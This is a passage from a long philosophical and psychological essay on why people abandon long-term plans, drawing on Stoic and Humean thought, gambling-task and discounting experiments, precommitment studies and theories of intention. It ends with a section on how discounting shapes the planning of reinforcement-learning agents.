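### The four charges without neutrality

Even if neutrality is false and Proximus is perfectly rational, the charges of blindness, shrinkage, reversal and haste may still apply to the medical student, because in each we compare what she does with her own considered judgement, not with a rule that all times count equally.

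If she overestimates how much she will enjoy the party just because it is tonight, she has a false belief, which even Hume would criticise. Even without this mistake, she may give the exam less weight this evening than she does whenever she thinks calmly about the course. This is shrinkage even if her calm judgement already includes some discount for time.

The charge that it is irrational to reverse a preference is easier to resist. O'Keefe compares the radical Cyrenaics to the philosopher David Gauthier, who writes that "practical reason takes its standpoint in the present". On this view, the student may have been right on Monday to favour revision and right on Thursday to favour the party. But then her decision on Monday did not bind her on Thursday, and she had no reason to make it. Anyone who makes plans relies on her later self to carry them out, so she has to treat an unexplained reversal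 as a failure.

Even the Cyrenaics thought prudence was valuable. O'Keefe suggests they could criticise someone who jumps without looking and breaks his leg, because he wanted to avoid pain in the next few minutes. We can criticise the student in a similar way if she resigns without thinking about her degree, or before weighing it. This has made her worse off by her own standards if the degree, discounted at whatever rate she chooses, would have outweighed the relief of leaving, but not if she discounts the future so steeply that she would have resigned anyway. A student who cared that little about later goods, though, would probably not have spent two years studying medicine.

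## Would people plan better without emotions?

Neurologists have studied patients who, roughly speaking, lost much of their capacity for emotion. These patients plan worse, although they should plan better if emotions are a main reason that people abandon good plans. Antonio Damasio concluded that people need emotions to make decisions that pay off later. The economist Robert Frank argued separately that anger and guilt serve our long-term interests because they make us ignore immediate costs. The Stoics, who wanted to be rid of most emotions, had answers to earlier versions of both arguments.

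### A card game for patients with frontal damage

A patient known as E.V.R. had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. He got a perfect score on a standard test of flexible reasoning, and he could solve social and ethical problems as well as anyone when a researcher described them to him. In his own life, however, he kept making decisions against his interests and didn't learn from the results. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game that reproduced this failing in the laboratory.

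The player starts with $2,000 in play money and tries to make as much profit as possible by turning over cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. The player wins money on every card, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the sizes of the penalties, or that the game stops after 100 cards.

| Deck | Win per card | Penalties | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
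|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Frequent and smaller | $1,250 | –$250 |
| B | $100 | Rare and larger | $1,250 | –$250 |
| C | $50 | Frequent and smaller | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | Rare and larger | $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players tried every deck and at first went back to A and B, probably because those decks pay more, but then moved to C and D. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept returning to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, so brain damage in general could not explain the difference. E.V.R. did no better when the researchers tested him three more times over the following months, while healthy players improved with practice.

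Bechara and colleagues concluded that the patients respond to whatever is immediate, good or bad, and ignore what comes later. They called this a "myopia" for the future. The patients might instead have cared too much about winning or too little about penalties, but two findings suggest otherwise. In the original game, the patients avoided a deck for a while after a heavy loss. In a reversed game, with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the researchers say that the immediate penalties influenced the patients more, though they give no figures.

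This myopia is odd because these patients can describe future outcomes as well as other people can. They may be unable to keep an outcome in mind long enough to reason about it, or they may think of it without any feeling, so the thought does not motivate them. The second explanation comes from Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is an emotional signal, arising in the body or in the brain's representation of the body, that a person has learnt to associate with a certain outcome. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) compares a negative marker to an alarm bell and a positive one to a beacon.

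Suppose the medical student imagines telling her parents that she has resigned and gets a sinking feeling. If Damasio is right, the feeling helps her reject the idea without working out what her degree is worth. Spinoza would have agreed that her knowledge needs some emotional force to hold back her shame. But he thought feelings about the future are usually too weak to do this, whereas Damasio thinks healthy people rely on them.

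### Do players feel their way to the good decks?

In 1997 Bechara's team repeated the game while measuring skin conductance, which rises when people begin to sweat. Healthy players developed a stronger response just before they chose from a bad deck, and they seemed to start favouring the good decks before they could say which ones were good. The patients never developed the response, and several kept choosing from the bad decks even after working out which ones were bad.

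Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than they had volunteered. Bechara's team had only asked them to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland interrupted 20 students after the first 20 cards, and then after every ten, and asked them to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. At every interruption, most of the students could identify a deck that had given them good results so far, and they did so more reliably in their answers than in their choices. An unconscious feeling isn't needed to explain how they found the good decks, although Maia and McClelland accept that they haven't ruled one out.

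In their reply, Bechara and colleagues said that the hypothesis never depended on players' ignorance. They had proposed that an emotional signal, conscious or not, helps people act on what they know. This proposal fits well with the patients who chose decks they knew were bad. The skin responses of healthy players are weaker evidence for it, because people also sweat when an outcome is uncertain. Maia and McClelland describe a version of the game in which the good decks had more variable pay-offs. Players sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still preferred them.

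Later studies have found only modest effects. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies of healthy players and found a correlation of 0.22 between the skin response before a choice and success in the game, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between players. Only eight studies allowed a comparison between the responses before bad and good decks. The difference was very small (a correlation of 0.10) and may be an overestimate, because studies that find no difference are less likely to be published. In one of the reviewed studies, players learnt to choose well without developing any such response.

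### Is it a failure to look ahead?

The card game may not test foresight. As Maia and McClelland point out, each penalty comes with the card that causes it, rather than later. A card from deck A wins $100 but costs $125 on average, a net loss of $25, while a card from deck C brings an average net gain of $25. Even someone who cared only about the next card should therefore choose C. Playing well requires learning from past cards, which depends on memory more than foresight.

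Another possible explanation for the patients' choices is the order of the cards. The first nine cards in one of the $100 decks carry no penalty, and the tenth costs $1,250. A player who has won $900 from that deck has good reason to prefer it, and has to change that preference after the loss. People with ventromedial damage find this sort of change difficult even in very simple games. They can report that the rules have changed, but they keep responding as before. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the $100 decks no longer looked better at the start, the patients did about as well as healthy players.

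Bechara and colleagues answered that the signal people need to stop doing what used to work is itself a somatic marker. But if the patients lack somatic markers, they should have had trouble with the reordered decks too. Maia and McClelland (2005) add that the damaged area has a direct connection to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, and that damage to the connected parts of the striatum causes the same difficulty. The brain could therefore make the correction without involving the body. They claim only that none of the evidence requires the hypothesis, not that they have disproved it.

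Choices between sooner and later rewards test foresight more directly. *The role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in reward valuation and future thinking* compared 12 patients with ventromedial damage to 41 healthy people, using hypothetical sums of money. The patients discounted later rewards more steeply. Both groups became more willing to wait when they imagined personal events that would happen around the time of the later reward. This is roughly what Posidonius would have predicted, since he thought people need a picture of a distant good or evil before it can move them. But *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, which mapped the damage in 33 patients, found a link between ventromedial damage and impatience only in an exploratory analysis, and not by the stricter standard the researchers had set.

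Damage to the insula, another area involved in bodily feeling, has the opposite effect. In *Reduced Sensitivity to Sooner Reward During Intertemporal Decision-Making Following Insula Damage*, Sellitto, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2016) found that patients with this damage were more willing than healthy people to wait for a larger sum. Losing part of the brain's system for feeling seems to have made immediate rewards less attractive to them. Bechara and colleagues themselves accept that patients who lack normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people in some tasks.

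The patients' difficulties in daily life are real, and there is some evidence that ventromedial damage makes people less willing to wait. The evidence that a lack of bodily signals causes these difficulties is much weaker. In *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*, Linquist and Bartol separate the question of whether emotions are important in practical decisions from Damasio's account of how they work, since emotions could be important even if that account is wrong. The patients also differ from healthy people in more than their emotions, so their cases cannot show what would happen to someone who lost only their emotions.

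### Anger and a stolen briefcase

Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) gives an example of how anger can protect a person's interests. Smith wants to steal Jones's $200 briefcase. If he does, Jones can press charges and get it back, but the day in court will cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about money, he can safely steal the briefcase, because Jones will let the matter drop. But if Smith expects Jones to be angry enough to go to court whatever it costs, he will leave the briefcase alone.

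Suppose ten people are tempted to steal from Jones over the years, and his reputation for anger deters eight of them.

| Jones's response to a theft | Thefts | Total cost to Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs the cost and lets it go | 10 | 10 × $200 = $2,000 |
| Gets angry and presses charges | 2 | 2 × $300 = $600 |

Each time Jones goes to court, he loses $100 more than if he had let the thief keep the briefcase. His anger still saves him $1,400 overall, because it deters most thieves. It would lose him money if seven or more of the ten thieves stole from him anyway.

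Guilt can make a promise credible in the same way. Suppose a woman wants to borrow $1,000 for a year without a written contract. She can turn it into $1,500, and she offers to repay $1,100. If she cares only about money, she will keep the whole $1,500. The lender foresees this and refuses, so neither gains anything. But if he knows she would feel terrible about cheating him, he can lend her the money. He then gains $100 and she gains $400. Frank thinks love works similarly. Two people can safely give up other prospects for each other if neither will leave as soon as someone better comes along.

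These emotions help only if other people can detect them, and Frank suggests that blushes and facial expressions are useful signs because they are hard to fake. He also thinks guilt can make up for steep discounting. Any punishment for cheating may be months away, so it has little influence on someone tempted today. Guilt is felt immediately, so it isn't discounted as the punishment is and can counteract the temptation.

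Jones's anger is still blind in the sense used earlier, because he is angry with Smith about one briefcase and isn't thinking about later thieves. If his anger depended on the consequences, it would disappear whenever he expected to lose by going to court, for instance if he were about to leave town and nobody would ever hear what he had done. A thief who knew this would wait until then. The anger deters thieves only because Jones doesn't stop to calculate.

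Natural selection or upbringing may have given people such emotions because they are useful on the whole, though not in every case. If two people each have a reputation for revenge and one accidentally injures the other, both may suffer for years. If the medical student had answered the lecturer back, her shame and anger might have discouraged him from ridiculing her again. If she resigns, she gives up a great deal for a threat that no longer protects her, because she won't be in his lectures.

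### Gratitude and sadness

Frank's examples concern dealings with other people, but emotions can also change how willing people are to wait for money. In *Gratitude*, David DeSteno, Ye Li and colleagues (2014) had about 75 people write about a time they felt grateful, a time they felt happy, or an ordinary day. The participants then chose between sums of money now and larger sums later, with a chance of receiving what they chose. On average, the happy and neutral groups would give up $85 in three months for $55 now, while the grateful group wanted $63 now.

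Happiness made no such difference, so a pleasant mood alone does not explain the result. But the grateful people were still very impatient. They would give up about a quarter of the money to avoid a three-month wait, instead of about a third.

Sadness had the opposite effect in *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, by Jennifer Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber (2013). In three experiments, they put people in a sad or neutral mood, then offered them money now or later. To avoid a three-month wait, the typical sad person accepted 13% to 34% less than the typical person in a neutral mood. In the third experiment, sad people were more eager to have something immediately, but no more impatient when every reward was delayed. On the quasi-hyperbolic curve, sadness increased the fixed penalty on delayed rewards but didn't change the rate of discounting after that. Sad people should therefore be more likely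 than others to make a patient plan and then abandon it when the sooner reward becomes available.

Disgust is also unpleasant, but it didn't make people more impatient. It may still affect decisions in other ways. *Normatively irrelevant disgust interferes with decision under uncertainty* reports that disgust unrelated to the card game made people play it worse. Simonovic and colleagues describe related experiments in which players made better choices when they held pleasant words in mind during the game, and worse choices when the words were unpleasant.

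Ye Li and Lerner worked on both the gratitude study and the sadness study, so replications by independent teams would strengthen the case considerably. The emotions in these experiments were also unrelated to the money. A person who remembers a friend's kindness and then waits for $85 is not grateful for the $85, and nothing suggests that her gratitude involves thinking about what she will do with it in three months. Like Jones's anger, her gratitude has a good long-term effect without being about the future.

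Even so, the grateful people were more patient than those in a neutral mood, so calming down may not always be the best way to become more patient.

### Can a calm person do all that anger does?

Aristotle's followers told the Stoics that people need anger in battle, in self-defence and when they punish. Seneca replies in *On Anger* that reason can do all of this better. A good man will defend his father from attack out of duty, without having to lose his temper first (I.12). Gladiators rely on skill, and anger makes them drop their guard (I.11).

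Seneca's most relevant example is Fabius, the Roman general who faced Hannibal after a series of disastrous defeats. Fabius avoided battle and wore the enemy down over time. Seneca says Fabius saved Rome because he knew how to wait, which angry people do not (I.11). He adds that anger is unreliable even for revenge, since it starts violently and then fades, sometimes before the angry person has done what he set out to do (I.17). If Seneca is right, anger is badly suited to any plan that takes longer than the anger lasts.

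In *The Case for and against Eradication of Emotion*, Sorabji largely agrees with Seneca about anger, which he says Seneca would replace with firmness of purpose. But he admits that a show of anger is sometimes the best way to stop a bully, or to make someone notice that other people have feelings. Seneca repeats the Epicurean answer that a calm person can pretend to be angry.

Frank would object that pretence works only while it is rare or difficult. If anyone could fake rage convincingly, thieves would stop taking it seriously. A calm Jones can instead press charges against the first thief, tell everyone about it, and count the $300 as an investment in the safety of his next nine briefcases. This is ordinary long-term planning and needs no anger. It stops working when he has no more briefcases to protect, because a calculating Jones would then let the thief go.

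A Stoic Jones would not have this problem. As Sorabji explains, the Stoics punish to correct the wrongdoer, much as a doctor treats a patient. This reason applies to the last thief as much as to the first, so Smith could expect a Stoic to go to court even when he would lose money by it. Frank's argument therefore shows that people benefit from having a motive, such as anger or a firm principle, that they will act on even when they lose by it. Seneca's position is weak here because few people hold a principle firmly enough to lose a day's pay for it, whereas almost anyone can get angry.

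### The feelings a Stoic keeps

The evidence from Damasio's patients with ventromedial damage seems to be a serious problem for the Stoics. The Christian writer Lactantius had already objected that someone without emotions would have no motive to do anything. In *Stoic Moral Psychology*, Roberson (2013) uses this evidence to argue that Chrysippus' plan to eliminate the passions is neither possible nor desirable.

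But the Stoics wanted to keep some feelings. They thought that emotions involve mistaken judgements, but that the sage, their ideal wise person, has "good feelings" that involve no mistake. Joy replaces pleasure, wish replaces appetite, and caution replaces fear. Distress has no counterpart, because the sage never has anything bad of his own to be distressed about. Wish and caution are about the future, so a Stoic planner would lose panic and craving but still want good things and be wary of bad ones. The Stoics also thought that people can pursue health or money energetically without believing that their happiness depends on getting it. Sorabji suspects that brain damage of this kind flattens ordinary desires as well as emotions. If so, the patients have lost much that Chrysippus meant to keep, and their planning is weak evidence of how well his sage would plan.

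The patients are better evidence against a cruder ideal, that of a person who relies on calculation and has no feelings at all. Several of them knew which decks were bad and still chose from them, so whatever the explanation, knowing the better option was not enough to make them choose it.

In *Stoic Emotion*, Becker (2004) thinks modern Stoics should give up the hope, which Chrysippus may have held, that training can prevent violent feelings from ever arising. Some brain structures produce fear or rage before a person has time to judge anything. A hormone that helps regulate digestion can also cause anxiety when it enters the bloodstream directly, even if there is nothing to be anxious about. Becker says training can't abolish these reactions, just as it can't abolish sweating. It can still change what people believe and do after the first reaction, and Seneca thought anger began at that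 later stage.

A Stoic could probably accept some of the feelings that help people wait. A borrower who is wary of cheating her lender will repay him as reliably as one who dreads feeling guilty. Gratitude is harder to accept when it rests on the belief that a friend's gift was a great good, which the Stoics would call false because they think only virtue is good. But gladness at the friend's kindness, which is a virtue, would be close to joy. Nobody has tested whether this gladness would make someone as patient as the people in DeSteno's experiment.

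The evidence therefore counts against the claims that emotions always favour the near term and that people would plan best without emotions. It doesn't show that anger, guilt or gratitude responds to later consequences, and an emotion that doesn't will keep pushing people the same way after it has stopped helping. The medical student's horror of looking foolish in front of her classmates may have made her study hard for two years, but now that they have all laughed at her, it is driving her to resign.

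## How can a person protect a long-term plan?

How to protect a plan depends on what usually goes wrong with it. Someone who overestimates how much she will enjoy a party needs a better estimate. That won't help someone who already thinks her exam matters more but still wants to go out. She may have to arrange things so that she can't go.

### Making the estimate early

If the nearness of a pleasure inflates people's estimates of it, they can make those estimates earlier. On Monday the medical student could write down how much she expects to enjoy Thursday's party and how much she would mind doing badly in the exam. If she reads the note on Thursday and now expects to enjoy the party twice as much, though she has learnt nothing new about it, she has good reason to trust the earlier estimate. Like Plato's art of measurement, the note helps her correct for nearness, and she doesn't need a formula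 for turning apparent sizes into true ones.

Early estimates can be wrong too. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack study, people who had just eaten underestimated how hunger would affect their choices. The student may not foresee on Monday how lonely she will be after three evenings of studying. The note also won't help if she agrees with it on Thursday but still wants to go.

### Picturing the future

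Posidonius thought that a distant good or evil moves people only when they have an image of it. Psychologists call imagining specific events in one's own future "episodic future thinking". Peters and Büchel (2010), in *Episodic future thinking reduces reward delay discounting*, tested whether this kind of imagining makes people more patient. Participants listed upcoming events, such as a wedding or a holiday, then chose between smaller, sooner sums of money and larger, later ones. In one condition, a few words next to the later sum reminded them of an event planned for around the day they would receive it.

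People discounted the later money less steeply when they saw these reminders, and those who formed more images changed their choices more. A second experiment gave the same result and ruled out the explanation that the reminders worked only by making people think about dates. *Formal Comparison of Dual-Parameter Temporal Discounting Models in Controls and Pathological Gamblers* pools the 46 people from both experiments. Its test statistic implies a modest average change of about 0.37 standard deviations.

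Many others have since tried the method. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* counts 24 experiments, 20 of which found the expected drop in discounting. Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, in *Promoting Farsighted Decisions via Episodic Future Thinking*, combined 48 articles covering nearly 3,900 people and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. With an effect of this size, the average person who imagined the future would be more patient than about 67% of those who didn't. One correction for unpublished studies reduced the estimate to 0.30. *A meta-analysis of the effects of episodic future thinking on delay discounting* reports an effect of 0.52 from 47 studies, but it presumably shares many experiments with the 48-article review.

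What people imagine matters. Rösch and colleagues found a larger effect (0.71) when people pictured the later reward itself or what it would bring, such as spending the money, than when they pictured any future event (0.39). Pleasant events had a clear effect, and neutral events had a weak effect or none. Unpleasant events had no detectable effect, though too few studies used them to settle the matter. So the student should probably picture her first day as a doctor. Locke similarly recommended contemplating an absent good until one is uneasy without it.

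The evidence is weaker outside the laboratory. In *Effects of 6-month episodic future thinking training on delay discounting, weight loss*, Epstein, Paluch and colleagues (2022) studied 64 people at risk of diabetes, all on the same weight-loss programme. From the seventh week, one group wrote vivid descriptions of seven events they were looking forward to, from one month to ten years away. An app prompted them to imagine these events up to three times a day. The other group got prompts to think about recent decisions. By the end of six months, the first group discounted later rewards less steeply, even without reminders of the events. But they did no better than the others in weight, blood sugar or exercise. The trial was small and could have missed a moderate benefit. In *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025), the technique also made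 no significant difference to how people valued nearer and later years of life.

Weak imagination may not be what makes most people impatient. Rösch and colleagues describe patients with amnesia who are severely impaired at imagining their own future, yet discount later money no more steeply than other people do. Picturing future events doesn't make them more patient, however. Vivid pictures can also mislead people, who tend to overestimate how strong a future pleasure will be and how long it will last. People who only fantasise about success may work less hard for it. To change their behaviour for long, they may also need to think about what could get in the way.

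### Rehearsing misfortune

The Cyrenaics and the Stoics advised people to think about misfortunes before they happened. *Exercises Concerned with Time and the Self* traces the practice back at least to Anaxagoras, an earlier philosopher who said, when told of his son's death, "I knew I had begotten a mortal."

The Cyrenaics and others argued that surprise is often the only cause of distress. Failing to win a lottery, for example, is a disaster only for someone who thought she had won. Cicero added that misfortunes seem smaller once people have had time to think about them, and that someone who thinks about a misfortune beforehand has already done this thinking when it comes.

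Epicurus objected that people who anticipate misfortunes make them always present, including those that would never have happened. He advised people to recall past pleasures and look forward to future ones instead. The Stoics thought they could avoid his objection, because on their theory a person feels fear only if she judges that what is coming is bad. A Stoic imagines losing his family without judging the loss to be bad. But this defence doesn't help anyone who thinks such a loss would be terrible.

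Epicurus is right about people who rehearse everything, since most of what they imagine will never happen. His objection is weaker when the misfortune is likely, the rehearsal takes a few minutes, and a surprised person might do something she can't undo. Many medical students, for example, will eventually give a wrong answer in front of their classmates. A student would lose little by imagining this once and deciding what she would do for the rest of that day. She would still be humiliated, but she would be less likely to mistake an ordinary humiliation for the end of her career.

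### Ulysses and the mast

Rehearsal prepares people for a shock, but they can predict many temptations. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begs to be released. He expects the song to change what he wants, so he acts beforehand, while he still has the preference he trusts.

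Precommitment means acting now to remove or penalise an option that one expects to be tempted by later. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster describes binding oneself as carrying out one decision to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. He requires the first decision to work through the outside world, as Ulysses's ropes do, so resolving to be strong doesn't count. Rachlin and Green's pigeons precommitted in a simple way when they chose early and picked the key that led only to the larger reward.

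The economist Thomas Schelling collected modern examples. One, in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1983), is a clinic in Denver that treated people addicted to cocaine. A patient who was a doctor, for example, could leave the clinic a letter to the state medical board confessing his drug use. If a random test later found cocaine, the clinic would mail the letter.

A penalty has to be large enough to deter a person at the moment of temptation, and delay weakens a penalty just as it weakens a reward. In our earlier example, the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 could have 50 units on day 10 or 100 on day 15. On day 10 she values the larger reward at 16.7, so an immediate fine of 34 for taking the 50 would be enough to stop her. If the fine were due five days later, she would divide it by six, so it would have to be more than 200.

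Ulysses also had an unusually simple problem. He knew when the temptation would come and when it would end, and nothing he might learn from the Sirens could have made it wise to jump. Other people may have good reasons to want to be released from a commitment. Schelling discusses a woman who asks her obstetrician before the birth to refuse her anaesthesia, and then asks for it during labour. The doctor has to decide which request to respect, and the earlier one doesn't automatically take priority.

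Someone who can't bind herself to a plan can instead use what Strotz called consistent planning. She predicts what she will do later and chooses the best plan that she would carry out. If the student knows that she will go out on Thursday whatever she decides on Monday, she can study on Wednesday.

### Savings accounts that lock

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested precommitment with customers of a rural bank in the Philippines. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), they describe offering a randomly chosen group an account that paid ordinary interest but locked the money away until it reached a date or balance the customer had chosen. Of those offered the account, 28% accepted. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more impatience about the present than about the future were especially likely to accept.

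After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group that received the offer than in the control group. This comparison includes the customers who turned the account down, so the difference isn't just due to keen savers choosing to open one. Balances started low, however, so the increase in money was much smaller than the percentage suggests.

Later trials had more mixed results:

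- In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Filipino smokers an account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% accepted, but those who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who didn't.
- In *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (2013), Pascaline Dupas and Jonathan Robinson found that a simple box for keeping money safe helped people in Kenya save for health costs. Restricting the money to health costs helped only some of them, perhaps because they then couldn't use it for other emergencies.
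- In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John let Filipino savers choose their own penalty for missing regular payments. Savings rose on average, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty.

John's result shows a weakness in precommitment. People have to predict their own behaviour to choose a suitable penalty, and those who are too optimistic about themselves will choose one that is too weak to keep them to their plan, and then incur it. Most people in these trials refused a commitment. Some may not have needed one, but others may have wrongly thought they didn't.

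### Hume on government

Hume thought that people's preference for what is near was too strong for private remedies, and that this was why they set up governments (*Treatise* 3.2.7). He says that when he considers an action a year away, he always resolves to choose the greater good, but as the time approaches, the nearer good tempts him away. He tries reflection, friends' advice and repeated resolutions, finds them all ineffective, and would gladly accept any other restraint.

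The same weakness threatens justice. Everyone benefits in the long run if people keep their promises and respect each other's property, but breaking these rules often brings an immediate gain. Each person also sees others breaking them and fears being the only honest one. Hume says people "cannot change their natures", so they change their situation. They appoint magistrates who are content with their position and have little to gain from most injustices. These magistrates have an immediate interest in enforcing the rules, and the threat of punishment gives everyone else a more immediate reason to obey.

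Like Ulysses giving orders to his crew, people can agree to this because they do so in advance, when the gains from injustice are too distant to tempt them. But magistrates also prefer immediate gains, and Hume later accepts that their passions may lead them into cruelty and ambition (3.2.9). His solution also protects people mainly from each other's short-sightedness rather than their own. No magistrate has an immediate interest in whether the student revises for her exam, though a friend who has agreed to study with her may have one.

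### Treating the matter as settled

People often abandon a plan because they reconsider whether to keep it. Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argues that intentions are useful largely because they settle this question. People have little time to think, and they need to coordinate what they do today with what they and others will do later. Once the student has decided to revise on Thursday, she can borrow the notes she needs and tell her friends she isn't coming. If she reconsidered every hour, she couldn't make these arrangements. Bratman concludes that it is reasonable to make a habit of reconsidering plans only when there is a special reason to.

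He doesn't think deciding to do something creates a further reason to do it. If it did, people could make a foolish act sensible just by deciding to do it.

Richard Holton applies a similar idea to temptation in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). He defines a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to resist desires she expects to have later. He uses "weakness of will" for giving up a resolution too readily, and distinguishes this from akrasia. If the student goes to the party because she has changed her mind about which choice is better, she isn't akratic, but she may well be weak-willed in Holton's sense.

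Holton points out that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires. If the student reconsiders while she can hear the music, she is likely to decide in favour of the party. She does better not to reconsider, even though she knows she is tempted. Holton allows that it is sometimes reasonable to reconsider a resolution, for instance when circumstances have changed so much that it no longer serves its purpose. But feeling the desire that the resolution was meant to defeat is not such a change.

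One objection is that it is irrational to keep to a plan one now thinks is worse. If the student thinks going to the party would be best, she acts against her own judgement by staying in. Holton can reply that someone who hasn't reconsidered hasn't reached that judgement. It can be reasonable for her not to reconsider, even if she would reasonably change her mind if she did. This is a good reply, but it doesn't apply to someone who has already reconsidered and now prefers the party.

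In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), Bratman suggests that such a person should also consider whether she will later be glad that she kept to her plan. The student probably expects to be glad when she sits the exam. The objector can answer that if she already cares about this, it is part of her judgement, and if she doesn't, it gives her no reason. But her judgement this evening is one of several she has made about the same choice, and she has grounds to think it the least reliable. If she trusts her latest judgement whenever it changes, she will be unable to carry out any plan that involves a temptation. The drawback of habitually keeping resolutions is that she will sometimes miss a party she should have gone to.

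### Personal rules and compulsion

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), Ainslie gives a different explanation of how people keep resolutions. He argues that someone who follows a personal rule treats each choice as a precedent. If the student goes out this Thursday, she expects to go out on later Thursdays too, so she is deciding about the whole series of Thursdays rather than just this one.

This can change which option a hyperbolic discounter prefers. On day 10, the more patient one from earlier, with k = 0.25, values an immediate 50 units more than 100 units in five days, which are worth 44.4 to her. But if she will face the same choice ten days later and expects to choose the same way both times, the two smaller rewards are together worth 50 + 14.3, or 64.3, and the two larger ones 44.4 + 21.1, or 65.5, so she waits. With k = 1, even fifty such choices would not be enough to make her wait.

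Ainslie warns that such rules can become compulsive. A rule works because each lapse threatens everything that depends on the rule, so a single lapse can seem like a disaster. Someone who breaks her diet once may decide that it has failed and stop trying, or may refuse to notice how much she is eating. Others become so afraid of setting a bad precedent that they keep the rule even when it defeats its purpose, like a miser who never spends his savings. The student might skip her best friend's wedding because she has never missed a Thursday at her desk.

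She could allow herself exceptions, but if she decides on them when a party comes up, every party may look exceptional. It is safer to set them in advance, for example by taking one Thursday off each month.

### The student's two temptations

The parties happen every week and the student knows how she will feel about them, so she has nothing to gain by imagining them in advance as misfortunes. Reconsidering her plan at eight o'clock is more likely to harm it than help it. On Monday, she can agree to meet a friend in the library on Thursday, so that going to the party would immediately let the friend down. Because the temptation keeps returning, she could also make a rule that allows her one free evening a month. If all this fails, she can move her revision to Wednesday.

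The urge to resign comes without warning and may never come again. She can't arrange a penalty for a situation she hasn't foreseen, and a personal rule for repeated choices doesn't fit a choice she may face only once. She also shouldn't make it impossible to leave, because she might discover that medicine doesn't suit her. She needs time before she decides. Locke thought that people could suspend a desire while they examined it, but someone walking to the office in a rage may not think of doing so. She could resolve at the start of the course never to decide about leaving on a day when she is upset, and to speak to her tutor first. The university could help by letting students withdraw a resignation within two weeks. If she still wants to leave by then, her shame will probably have faded enough for her to ask whether she wants to be a doctor.

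## What follows for designing artificial agents with long-term goals?

People have little control over how steeply they discount the future, but the designer of an artificial agent can choose the rate. An artificial agent is a program that acts to achieve a goal, such as winning at chess, steering a robot or booking a holiday. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which the program receives a number, called a reward, after its actions and adjusts how it acts to collect more reward. Such an agent prefers one outcome to another if its calculations give the first a higher value, whether or not it feels anything.

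Most such agents have no considered judgement apart from these calculations, so we can't call them short-sighted by their own standards, as we could with the medical student. We have to compare their choices with what their designers wanted.

### How much should a later reward count?

Designers mostly use exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor for each step of delay. The table shows what a reward of 1,000 is worth to an agent now under different discount factors.

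| Factor per step | 1,000 after 100 steps | 1,000 after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.03 | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 366 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 905 | 368 |
| 0.9999 | 990 | 905 |

Even with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an agent prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 1,000 after 1,000 steps. A robot that acts ten times a second takes those 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

Like any exponential discounter, this agent never reverses a preference just because time passes. Committing itself to a plan in advance would not help, because, like Parfit's Proximus, it has no better plan to protect. Only the designer can correct the fault, by raising the discount factor.

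Lattimore and Hutter (2011) explain in *Time Consistent Discounting* that without discounting, an agent that might run forever may be unable to compare two plans, because the total reward from each may be infinite. Exponential discounting keeps the totals finite. We can also read the discount factor as the chance that the agent is still running after each step, so 0.99 suits an agent with a 1% chance of shutting down permanently at every step. If the real chance of shutdown is far smaller, the agent neglects rewards that it would probably still be running to collect.

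### When does an agent keep to its own plan?

Strotz had shown that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is, a planner will keep to its plans only if it discounts exponentially. Lattimore and Hutter consider agents whose discounting may also change with age, as people may become less short-sighted when they get older. Let d_k(t) be the weight that an agent gives, at step k, to a reward that arrives at step t. The agent will keep to its plans in every possible environment exactly when, for each k, there is some number α_k such that:

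d_k(t) = α_k × d_1(t), for every t from k onwards

In other words, the agent may scale its remaining weights up or down, but only if it keeps their proportions the same. To see why, suppose that on day 1 an agent gives days 1 to 4 the made-up weights in the first row.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on day 1 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Weights on day 2, same proportions | – | 8 | 6 | 2 |
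| Weights on day 2, by distance alone | – | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The agent can have a reward of 3 on day 2 or a reward of 5 on day 3. On day 1 it values them at 12 and 15, so it plans to wait. If it keeps the same relative weight between the two days, it values the rewards at 24 and 30 on day 2 and still waits. If it weights rewards only by how far away they are, it values them at 24 and 20 on day 2 and takes the smaller reward. The proof uses choices like this one. Whenever the relative weight of two dates changes, some pair of rewards will make the agent switch.

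The condition allows some kinds of discounting that are not exponential. For example, an agent can count every reward equally until its last day and ignore everything afterwards. Its plans are stable because the last day stays fixed, but its designer must know the date in advance.

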